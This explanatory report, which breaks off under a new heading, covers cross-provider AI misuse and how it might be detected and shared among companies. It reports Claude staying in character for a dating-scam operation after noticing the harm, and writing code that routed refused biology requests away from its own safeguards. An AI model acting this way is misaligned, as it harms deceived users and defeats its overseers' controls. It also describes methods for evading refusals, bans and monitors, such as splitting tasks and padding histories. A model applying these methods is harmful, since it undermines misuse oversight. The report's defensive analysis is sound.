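The largest networks of accounts belong to companies that want Claude's answers for distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's reply, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had reported several more campaigns. The table gives Anthropic's figures, which cover different lengths of time.

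| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
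| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | No figure |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which a simple limit on daily use might catch. But Xiaomi's traffic averaged only about 13 exchanges per account per day. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through its network of 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Some accounts may have been much busier than others, but many probably looked like ordinary customers individually.

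Anthropic therefore looked for similarities between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent matching requests at coordinated times. Technical details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The content of the requests also helped. An instruction to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but Anthropic notes that the purpose becomes clear when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behavior from the same actors on their own services, which supported Anthropic's conclusions.

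Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the findings to argue for American limits on chip exports. Its reports do not include the account data an outsider would need to check who was responsible.

Even if all the attributions are right, they provide little evidence of how well a provider can detect a small dangerous project. Distillation leaves many traces because it needs a great many answers, while someone who needs help with five steps of a plan could ask for it in a few conversations.

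### Different providers for different parts of a job

In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 fake profiles, in conversations with at least 25,000 real users. The studio advertised the service as fully human. It also paid real people to join video calls and follow users on social media to make the profiles seem authentic.

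The studio used other companies' models for the rest of the work. A small model suggested replies for the paid workers, rated the attractiveness of faces and screened photographs. An image-editing model made the profile pictures. The models' roles did not overlap, so each provider saw only its own part.

The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed that users were paying to talk to someone they believed was real. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic later gave its findings to the other companies involved.

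A shared register might have shown that one studio was using all these models, but a legitimate companion app could use the same combination. Its advertising made the service fraudulent, and that was visible in the apps, not in the requests. Combining the providers' records would therefore have helped investigators find the full operation, but probably wouldn't have been enough to show that it was a scam.

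Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, divided a distillation campaign between two American providers. It used another company's leading model to solve cybersecurity exercises and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. Each provider could see part of the campaign, but only the one whose model solved the exercises could see the main material Zhipu was collecting.

A provider can sometimes see that a person plans to use another model but not whether they do. OpenAI banned an influence operation, probably from Russia, that had asked ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. It also banned a group of Chinese-speaking users who were working on phishing and had asked ChatGPT what else they could automate with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead.

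At least once, OpenAI and Anthropic have both caught the same actor. In 2024, OpenAI stopped an influence operation it called A2Z. The following year, Anthropic exposed an influence operation on its own service, and OpenAI linked the two using details in Anthropic's public report. The match shows that the actor used both providers, but not that it divided a single task between them or used both at once.

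### Moving on after a refusal or a ban

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report that was clearly about the same campaign, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

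OpenAI then found posts on several websites that matched the report. The posts did not appear to come from its models, and few people had seen them. The user's other reports mention open-weight models running on the operation's own computers, but they do not show whether a model replaced ChatGPT for this plan or people wrote the posts themselves. The campaign went ahead despite the refusal, and OpenAI learned this only because the user came back.

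Other operators have automated the switch to another service. In May 2026, Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and escapes the immune system. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The application described the researchers as civilians, although the work was to take place at a military institute.

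Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developers had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. It also worked with partners to take down the networks the platform used to reach Claude, but the operator regained access within days.

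The developers then changed the software to send sensitive biology requests directly to more permissive models. Before releasing an update, they ran a test that failed if one of these requests reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers presented the work as a way to avoid unnecessary refusals.

This change makes the platform harder to detect. Anthropic began its investigation after its safeguards blocked a request, and it will get fewer such warnings if the platform sends those requests to the company with the more permissive model. Only that company will then see them, and it may not consider them suspicious. A shared register of the requests providers refuse would have the same weakness, because people who know what a provider refuses can avoid sending it those requests.

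Anthropic does not claim that the scientists using the platform intended harm. It withheld their names because identifying them or their laboratories could put them at risk.

A person can also move to a weaker model from the same company. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's safeguards blocked this work on its stronger models, so all the exchanges took place on two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that these models mostly helped with clerical work and planning. The researcher kept working but received less useful answers, so refusals may be worthwhile even when people can get around them.

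The benefit disappears if another provider's model is just as good and has weaker safeguards. Zhipu first tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable, the best Claude model available to the general public, but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

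Banning accounts also doesn't always stop the work. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build software for monitoring the country's roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs a local model on the intelligence service's own computers, so it can keep operating without Claude.

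### Resellers and stolen accounts

One of the reseller networks Anthropic found managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Some of the accounts Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

A smaller reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers through one Claude account, which exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. One customer used the account for about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic's safeguards did not block the work because the application focused on making a virus weaker. Investigators linked the account to a group of banned accounts because both had logged in through the same intermediary computers.

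Resellers also work across providers. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and influence operations, describes publicly available software that combines accounts at several AI companies. The May 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that a Chinese hacking group had used such software to pool accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models, and that another group had tried to use a program that opens premium accounts automatically. The team says providers can detect some of this activity by analyzing the network connections associated with these services.

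The person who wrote a request may not know which provider received it. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, while the customers believed they were using a Chinese model. These requests included one company's internal plans and the passwords to a Russian government database. If Claude had flagged one of these requests as suspicious, the account details would have identified someone other than the customer who wrote it.

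MiniMax set up its own reseller through a company with no obvious connection to it. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that it was set up to collect customers' exchanges for distillation. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought such exchanges from data vendors, which is a way to obtain Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests.

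Some attackers use other people's accounts. A French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties worked for a month entirely on stolen access keys, rotating between them so that the traffic blended in with the real owners' traffic. For about three weeks, a group of data thieves used a key stolen from one victim to attack others. Demand for such access seems to be growing. Google's researchers found that prices for compromised AI accounts and credentials more than doubled in 2026, according to National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*.

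When someone uses a stolen key, flagging the account it belongs to puts suspicion on the victim. Some people who buy from resellers are victims too. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their real Claude credentials to sell to other resellers.

### What the companies' cases cannot show

Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Such cases can show that some people give different providers different jobs, but not how common this is, because nobody has counted the misusers outside this selection.

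The companies also report only what they detect. People who divide a task without any provider noticing are missing from the reports, so the published cases may overrepresent people who make mistakes or work on a very large scale. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was "increasingly" finding people who used several models. More people may have been doing this, or investigators may have become better at recognizing it, or both. By then, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks in under two years, which is a small sample for measuring a trend.

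The number of exchanges is a poor guide too. Anthropic counted more than 151 million for Alibaba and only a few thousand for the bird flu researcher, but those few thousand could matter more for public safety. The increase from 16 million exchanges in the February report to far more in September also reflects changes both in what companies did and in what Anthropic looked for.

Anthropic came closer to a systematic count when it searched 30 days of activity for scientific work linked to institutions of hostile states. It found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some could have had both peaceful and harmful uses. This is a reason not to treat disguised access as evidence of a weapons program, because scientists in a country that Anthropic does not serve have to hide their location to use Claude for any purpose.

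Even the sweep gives no base rate for request splitting. Anthropic did not publish how many accounts it searched, how many of the 35 efforts it considered concerning, or how many used more than one provider. The sweep also covered only particular institutions, so the results do not apply to customers in general.

Splitting a job into parts is also becoming normal. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers are increasingly moving from basic prompts to systems of several autonomous AI agents. In such a system, one agent may divide a job and give the parts to others. Legitimate software works this way too, so a provider that sees many small, separate requests has little reason to suspect that someone is hiding their overall purpose.

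### Brown and colleagues' test with question histories

Unlike the companies' cases, experiments can measure how well split work is detected, because researchers know which requests belong to an attack. In 2024, researchers showed that people could combine AI models to do harmful tasks that none of the models would do alone. Later experiments have tested whether a provider could detect this.

Brown and colleagues needed questions for which splitting would make a difference. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept those that well-guarded models refused, weak models got wrong, and strong models without such safeguards could answer. This left only 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity. When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5 the biology questions directly, they got the right answer about 1 percent of the time, mostly because GPT-5 refused. When a weak model split up the questions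 and combined GPT-5's replies, it got the right answer about 51 percent of the time. The questions were multiple choice, so some of those answers were lucky guesses, and answering a question correctly falls far short of building a weapon.

The researchers then measured each detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. A standard safety filter that read one message at a time scored 0.60 on the split questions, and 0.76 after the researchers trained it on examples of the attack.

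Detection improved when the provider in the experiment considered each user's history. The provider kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious messages, and a second model judged them together. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger of two models as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller one, so much of the benefit depended on how well the judge could connect the messages.

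A detector that keeps the most suspicious messages works better than one that reads the most recent ones, because an attacker can push old messages out of view by adding harmless questions. Harmless questions still weakened every detector, and Brown and colleagues report that these questions could raise the false-positive rate significantly. They do not give a single detection rate or false-positive rate for the system, since both depend on how many harmless questions the attacker adds and how readily the provider raises an alert.

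The users in the experiment were also artificial. The researchers made each one by drawing 10 to 400 messages from their sets of harmful and harmless questions. Real customers change subjects, return to old projects and share accounts, which could make detection easier in some cases and harder in others.

### Magnet's inventory of components

Isak and Dressman, who developed Magnet, first measured whether splitting a task across separate conversations makes it easier to get help. They gave nine models two harmful tasks, one involving phishing and one an improvised incendiary weapon. They presented each task as a single request, as a series of requests in one conversation, or as requests split across separate conversations. An attempt counted as successful if it produced at least half of the listed components.

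Across 1,080 attempts, the success rate was 18.7 percent for a single request, 26 percent when the work was split within one conversation, and 37.4 percent when it was split across separate conversations. Splitting did not meaningfully raise the success rate for two of the nine models. Models sometimes failed because an earlier step had gone wrong rather than because they refused a later one.

Magnet fills in its checklist of components from the answers a user has received. Suppose a dangerous project has five components. If Monday's conversation supplies the first and third, and Thursday's supplies the third and fourth, the user's record will contain the first, third and fourth. Repeating a request adds nothing to the record, and harmless conversations don't remove anything from it. Magnet flags the user once the record contains a large enough share of any project's components.

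The researchers compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 cases. One detector judged each conversation separately, while the other selected the 20 most suspicious messages from the user's whole history and judged them together. Some of the harmless cases came from real ChatGPT conversations and others from failed attacks.

Isak and Dressman report the share of attacks each detector caught and the share of its flags that were correct, but no false-positive rates. Their percentages fit a set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, so the false-positive rates can be calculated. The last column applies the resulting rates to a population in which one user in 1,000 is splitting a harmful task.

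| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged | Correct flags if 1 user in 1,000 is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 75 of 168 (45%) | 3 of 168 (1.8%) | 2.4% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 121 of 168 (72%) | 7 of 168 (4.2%) | 1.7% |
| Magnet | 126 of 168 (75%) | 6 of 168 (3.6%) | 2.1% |

Both detectors that looked across conversations caught many more attacks. Magnet caught only five more than the simpler one, but its detection rate fell less when an attacker flooded the history with copies of one conversation. With 25 copies, Magnet's rate fell from 73 to 66 percent, while the simpler detector's fell from 59 to 43 percent.

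The false-positive rates are very uncertain because they are based on only a few mistakes. But they would have to be far lower for most flags to be correct in a large population. About 95 percent of Magnet's flags were correct in the experiment only because half of the cases were attacks.

Magnet also relies on experts to list a project's components in advance, so it would miss a new kind of project no matter how many of its parts one user had collected.

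### Catching harm in time

A correct flag may still come too late. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested whether monitors could identify harm while there was still time to stop it. They assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents using tools such as email. In some, the user had split a harmful task into three to 13 smaller requests. Others contained harmless tasks, refusals, or malicious instructions hidden in material the agent read.

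The researchers credited a monitor only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completed the task. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would be too early because nothing harmful has happened yet, and a flag at message 71 would be too late.

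Of the 17 monitor versions tested, those that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on split tasks when timing did not matter. When timing mattered, all the monitors performed poorly on these tasks. A monitor that detects a split task only at the end could still help a provider ban the user, but it would not prevent the harm.

The researchers required the monitors to flag fewer than 10 percent of harmless transcripts. That limit may be reasonable if a person can check each flag before anyone acts on it, but where attacks are very rare, nearly all the flags would be wrong.

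The AUC of 0.95 is higher than Brown and colleagues' 0.86, but Pramod and colleagues set an easier task in one important respect. Each split task took place in a single conversation, so the monitor did not have to find the parts in separate places. A language model also wrote the agent's replies and simulated the results of its actions, which may have made the transcripts more regular than real ones.

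### When an account is not a person

All three experiments assume that the provider knows which requests belong together. Brown and colleagues, like Isak and Dressman, link the requests to one user, while Pramod and colleagues place them in one conversation. This assumption often fails in the companies' cases, in two opposite ways.

When one person spreads a project across many accounts, each account's record contains too little to reveal it. If someone obtains each of a project's five components through a different account, Magnet will show five users with one component each. A provider would have to link the accounts before combining their records. Isak and Dressman suggest using details that are harder to change than a username, such as payment methods or devices. Anthropic's investigators used shared payment methods and other technical traces to connect accounts in the distillation campaigns,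 but no experiment has measured how often that works for someone with only three or four accounts.

When many people use one account, the record contains too much. Suppose each of five components also has innocent uses, and an ordinary customer has a 10 percent chance of obtaining any one of them. If the components are independent, the chance that one customer obtains at least four is about 1 in 2,200. Now suppose that 12 such customers share a reseller's account. The chance that at least one of them obtains a particular component is

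1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

The chance that the account's record contains at least four of the five is then about 56 percent. Magnet would probably flag the account for a project that none of the customers was pursuing. The provider might still have good reason to close the account because the reseller broke the rules, but it would be wrong to tell other companies that the account belonged to someone building a weapon.

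None of the experiments divided a task between companies. Isak and Dressman sent all the parts of a task to models from the same family, and they expect an attacker would do better by sending each part to whichever model was least likely to recognize the harm. To detect that, companies would have to connect records across different accounts and databases.

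## What AI companies already share through the Frontier Model Forum

Six American companies already share information about threats to their AI models, but nothing they have published suggests that they link their user records. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025, members signed a voluntary agreement on what they could tell each other.

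### Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities

The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026):

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse.
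- Threats are attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it. Companies can pass on details of suspected attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

Of the information companies share through the Forum, information about threats is the most likely to identify someone, but the agreement defines threats narrowly. It would probably not cover the studio that used Claude to run fake dating profiles, because the studio was deceiving people rather than breaking into a model. Anthropic still warned the other companies involved, so companies can also share such information outside the Forum.

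A company that receives information may use it only for safety and security. It can use the information to improve its monitoring, build profiles of attackers, test its own models, strengthen their safeguards or create training data to fix a known weakness. The information can also inform research, internal policies and plans for handling incidents. The Forum says it has set up legal and technical systems to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but its public accounts do not explain how these systems work.

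Suppose one company discovers a jailbreak that gets its model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. It could send the wording to the other five without naming anyone, and each could try it on its own models, train them to refuse it and search for customers who had used it. This would make it harder to reuse the jailbreak at another provider, but it would do little against request splitting.

Members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could have good or harmful purposes.

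That guidance could discourage request splitting indirectly. The biology platform that Anthropic investigated sent sensitive requests to more permissive models, and it would have gained less by doing so if every provider had refused the same requests. But the Forum's members cannot make refusals uniform on their own. Neither SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). The Forum plans to try sharing information with AI companies that are not members.

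### What companies may pass on about users

Most of the shared information is technical and is not about individuals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice*. In limited circumstances, it may include online identifiers, information about users' prompts and the model's answers, and timestamps or technical details related to suspected misuse.

Investigators could use these details to link accounts at different companies. If one provider shared a network address, a few suspicious prompts and when it received them, another could look for an account that used the same address on the same evening. The address might belong to a university or a reseller, though, so a match would not prove that one person had used both accounts.

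The Forum may also give personal data to police in response to a valid legal demand. It says it keeps the data for as long as it needs them, and it sets no fixed deadline for deletion. By contrast, New Hampshire's PDMP must delete its records after three years.

The Forum's published arrangements differ greatly from a prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP). Nothing the Forum has published describes a register of AI users that a provider checks before answering a request. The arrangements are closer to Lantern, the system platforms use to share signals about child exploitation.

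| | PDMP | Lantern | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leads to a record | A pharmacy dispenses a monitored drug | A company finds a violation | A company chooses to share a flaw, threat or capability |
| People it may cover | Every patient who receives such a drug | People linked to a violation | Occasionally, users linked to suspected misuse |
| When gatekeepers use it | Often before granting a request | When they search for matches on their services | No published procedure |
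| Published figures | Searches and prescriptions in many states | Yearly counts of signals and actions | None on signals or users |

### What the Forum has not disclosed

The Forum has not published an error rate, nor has it published how many signals its members have exchanged, how many identified a user, or how many led a company to close an account. It says that the first year's results are promising and that the information has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gives no figures that would let an outsider judge these claims.

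In a 2025 assessment of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found it unclear how members implemented and used the agreement. The Forum has since explained the categories and permitted uses more fully, but outsiders still know little about how members use the agreement in practice.

Companies have good reasons to keep some of the material secret. Publishing a jailbreak would help people use it, and describing how a company recognizes attackers would help them avoid detection. But these reasons do not apply to yearly totals, which Lantern publishes about an equally sensitive subject.

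The Forum also does not describe a way to appeal if a company closes an account because of another company's signal. People can ask to see, correct or delete personal data that the Forum holds about them, but it may decline requests that are unreasonable or that would affect other people's rights. A user would also have to suspect that the Forum had their data before making such a request.

### Cooperation against distillation

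In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese companies copying their models' abilities, according to unnamed people familiar with the work cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The Star's longer version of the story, *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), adds that OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

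The companies have a safety reason to cooperate. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). If the copier then releases an open-weight model, anyone can use those abilities without a provider monitoring their use.

They also have a commercial reason. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said US officials estimated that unauthorized distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars in profit a year. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation by lack of permission rather than danger, so the term covers copying a model's skill at writing advertisements as well as its skill at hacking.

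Forum members may use shared information only for safety and security, but this rule does not fully separate the two motives, because blocking one account can serve both. Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that efforts against distillation should focus on measures, such as sharing threat intelligence and monitoring for misuse, that also help against other threats. By that standard, tools that link fraudulent accounts would be a better investment than tools that only recognize requests useful for training a rival model.

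The same overlap appears in the debate about open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers that powerful open-weight models are dangerous. Companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones, as Axios points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). This commercial motive is a reason to want evidence from someone who does not compete with the developers of open models, though it does not make the warnings false.

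The cooperation may be more limited than the April headlines suggested. Meserole told the House hearing in June that members had taken a conservative approach "to even have a conversation about how to identify distillation" because of antitrust law, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Both accounts could be true if the companies were sharing information that helped them recognize distillation but not coordinating their responses.

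### Antitrust law

US antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal without examining their effects in detail. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Sharing jailbreaks raises little concern under these rules. Agreeing not to serve a particular customer is riskier because it could look like a boycott, especially if the customer is a rival AI company. Sharing signals looks less like a joint refusal to sell if each provider investigates them and makes its own decision, as Lantern's members must.

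Companies had similar worries about sharing information on hackers. In 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to reassure them with a joint statement that antitrust law was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The agencies reasoned that technical details of an attack are very different from prices or business plans. The same reasoning seems to cover many signals about AI misuse, but the agencies did not address them. The statement also could not stop private companies or states from suing.

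The position became less certain in late 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They began a public inquiry into new guidance in February 2026, according to ProMarket, a publication on competition policy. As of August, they had issued no guidance on AI security.

Lawyers disagree about how much cooperation antitrust law prevents. The Just Security article describes antitrust fears as a central reason AI companies do not cooperate more, though it accepts that competition and personal rivalries may also play a part. Its writers had developed a proposal for legislation on the subject. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Six competitors have exchanged information under the Forum's agreement, which partly supports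 Miller's view. But Meserole's testimony suggests that caution has kept them from discussing subjects they may well be legally allowed to discuss.

FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. He was talking about agreements to limit AI development, which could affect competition far more than a warning about a fraudulent account. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included debate over whether such agreements needed special protection.

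### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

Congress went further than the 2014 statement by passing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act lets companies share technical information about cyber threats and defenses despite other laws that might prevent it. It also exempts this sharing from antitrust law and protects companies from some lawsuits. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

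AI companies can use the Act to share information when someone attacks a computer system. If a hacker uses a stolen access key, for example, the provider could probably share the hacker's network address. A series of questions about altering a virus would probably not qualify, because the danger is biological. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, so it might not cover someone who merely opens several accounts against a provider's rules.

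The Act is in force in early December 2026, but a law approved on September 2 set it to expire on December 11, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend its legal protections to 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Renewal is stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term extension include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). If the Act expires, companies could still share information where other laws allow it, but they would lose its explicit protection for new exchanges.

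In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to create a similar antitrust exemption for AI. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would cover information about serious risks including biological weapons, cyberattacks, and distillation by Chinese, Russian, North Korean or Iranian organizations when it significantly threatens national security. It probably wouldn't cover ordinary scams or most influence operations. The bill would also protect agreements to delay AI development or releases, which is more controversial than sharing signals.

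The bill would require companies that receive information to have internal controls on how they use it, and its exemption for sharing would not cover boycotts or exchanges of price information. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did had another purpose. That could be difficult in a distillation case, because stopping the copying also protects the companies' income.

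Even with an antitrust exemption, privacy laws might prevent a company from revealing a user's conversations. The bill does not override those laws, whereas the 2015 Act lets companies share cyber threat information despite them.

### Sharing conversations and account details

The main US law on disclosing stored messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally prohibits companies that provide communication or data storage services to the public from revealing the contents of customers' communications. Exceptions include when a user consents or when disclosure is necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property.

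Congress wrote the law long before people typed requests to AI models, and it is unclear how it applies to these requests. A conversation with a model resembles a message in some ways, but the provider also writes the replies. Even if the law applies, a company might argue that users consented by accepting its terms, or that it had to share their prompts to stop an attack on its service. The second argument is stronger when users are attempting distillation than when they are planning to harm someone else, because distillation directly affects the provider's property.

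The law is much less strict about sharing account records than about sharing what a person wrote. A provider can generally give another private company a customer's email address or network address, unless its own privacy promises or other laws prevent it. But these records are often the least useful for checking an accusation, because they don't show what the customer wrote.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes less between conversations and account details, because both are personal data if they relate to an identifiable person. The Forum says it may rely on "legitimate interest", one of the legal grounds for using such data. The companies must have a genuine purpose, such as preventing an attack, and must need the data for it, and the person's rights must not outweigh that purpose.

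A targeted warning about a suspected attacker would meet that test more easily than a shared record of everyone's prompts. Prompts can also reveal information about health, religion or sexuality, which the GDPR generally forbids companies to use without an additional legal justification. The Dutch data protection authority raised a similar concern about pooling bank payments, though a payment to a clinic usually reveals less than a conversation about an illness.

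People in Europe can also object to the use of their data and complain to a regulator. Under the GDPR, an organization that gets someone's personal data from another source must normally tell that person, although it may not have to if doing so would seriously undermine the purpose of using the data. Companies could use that exception to avoid alerting a suspected attacker, but then someone they had wrongly accused wouldn't know about the signal either.

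Because the Forum operates from the United States, it needs safeguards for data it receives from Europe, such as contracts with standard privacy terms. American export controls may restrict some technical information sent to Europe, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on both export controls and antitrust.

### Government channels

Many leading AI developers also share information voluntarily with the US government, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. Meserole advised strengthening channels like these before creating new ones, but the government has since added more.

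In July 2026, the White House announced a group where AI developers and providers of essential services can share information about software vulnerabilities and coordinate their responses, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group includes some developers of open-source models, unlike many arrangements among the leading companies. It is meant to help hospitals, banks and energy companies fix weaknesses that AI has found. Members can report a flaw in hospital software without identifying any AI user.

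President Trump's AI task force has been discussing a wider range of information. At a November 12 meeting, members considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. They also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, but EconoTimes describes no new rule or legal protection. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the federal cybersecurity agency was missing from public discussions about the task force, and that experts warned this could hamper its work with essential services.

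There are also plans for an AI information sharing and analysis center. Companies in other industries already use such centers to exchange warnings about cyberattacks. ProMarket describes the proposed AI center as a way to share information about AI security threats across essential industries. It could reach many organizations outside the Forum, but a hospital, for example, would have little use for the names of people an AI provider suspected of splitting requests.

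Government involvement would also change what companies can share about users. The Stored Communications Act generally allows a provider to give a customer's account records to another company, but restricts giving them to the government without legal process, consent or an emergency. The Forum says it wants to explore sharing with government partners, but warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange exposes them to new reporting duties. Meserole wants the government to clarify when the public could obtain information that companies provide voluntarily.

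## Whether AI providers could and should keep a shared register

AI providers could build a shared register with existing technology. Deciding what to put in it is harder, because current systems differ widely in what must happen before one gatekeeper tells another about a person.

| System | How it identifies people | What it records | What triggers sharing | Who acts | Known effect | Known cost |
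|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDMPs | Name, birth date, address | Dispensed controlled drugs | Every prescription filled | Doctors and pharmacists, sometimes police | Must-check laws cut the share of Medicare opioid users with five or more prescribers by 8% | Some patients lost treatment, and some people probably turned to heroin |
| Cold-medicine log | Identity document | Pseudoephedrine purchases | Every purchase | The pharmacist, on the system's instruction | Enforced limits but did not reduce the number of methamphetamine labs | A record of everyone who buys the medicine |
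| TMNL | Pseudonyms for bank accounts | Business customers' payments | Every payment | The customer's bank | No published figures | Analysis of ordinary customers' payments |
| COSMIC | Customer details | Warning signs about business customers | Enough signs from a set list | Each bank, after its own assessment | Little public evidence | Little public evidence |
| Lantern | Usernames, email addresses | Signs of child sexual exploitation | A company finds a violation | Each company, after its own review | Action on 31,504 accounts in 2025 | Unknown number of wrong signals |
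| Frontier Model Forum | Occasionally, online identifiers | Flaws, threats, dangerous capabilities | A company chooses to share | Each company | No published figures | No published figures |

PDMPs and the cold-medicine log can record everyone because pharmacies deal with people under their legal names. TMNL could follow payments between banks because banks check who their customers are. The companies in Lantern and the Forum often know only a user's email address. An AI register modeled on PDMPs would need identity checks that AI providers do not usually make.

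### Where AI differs from medicine

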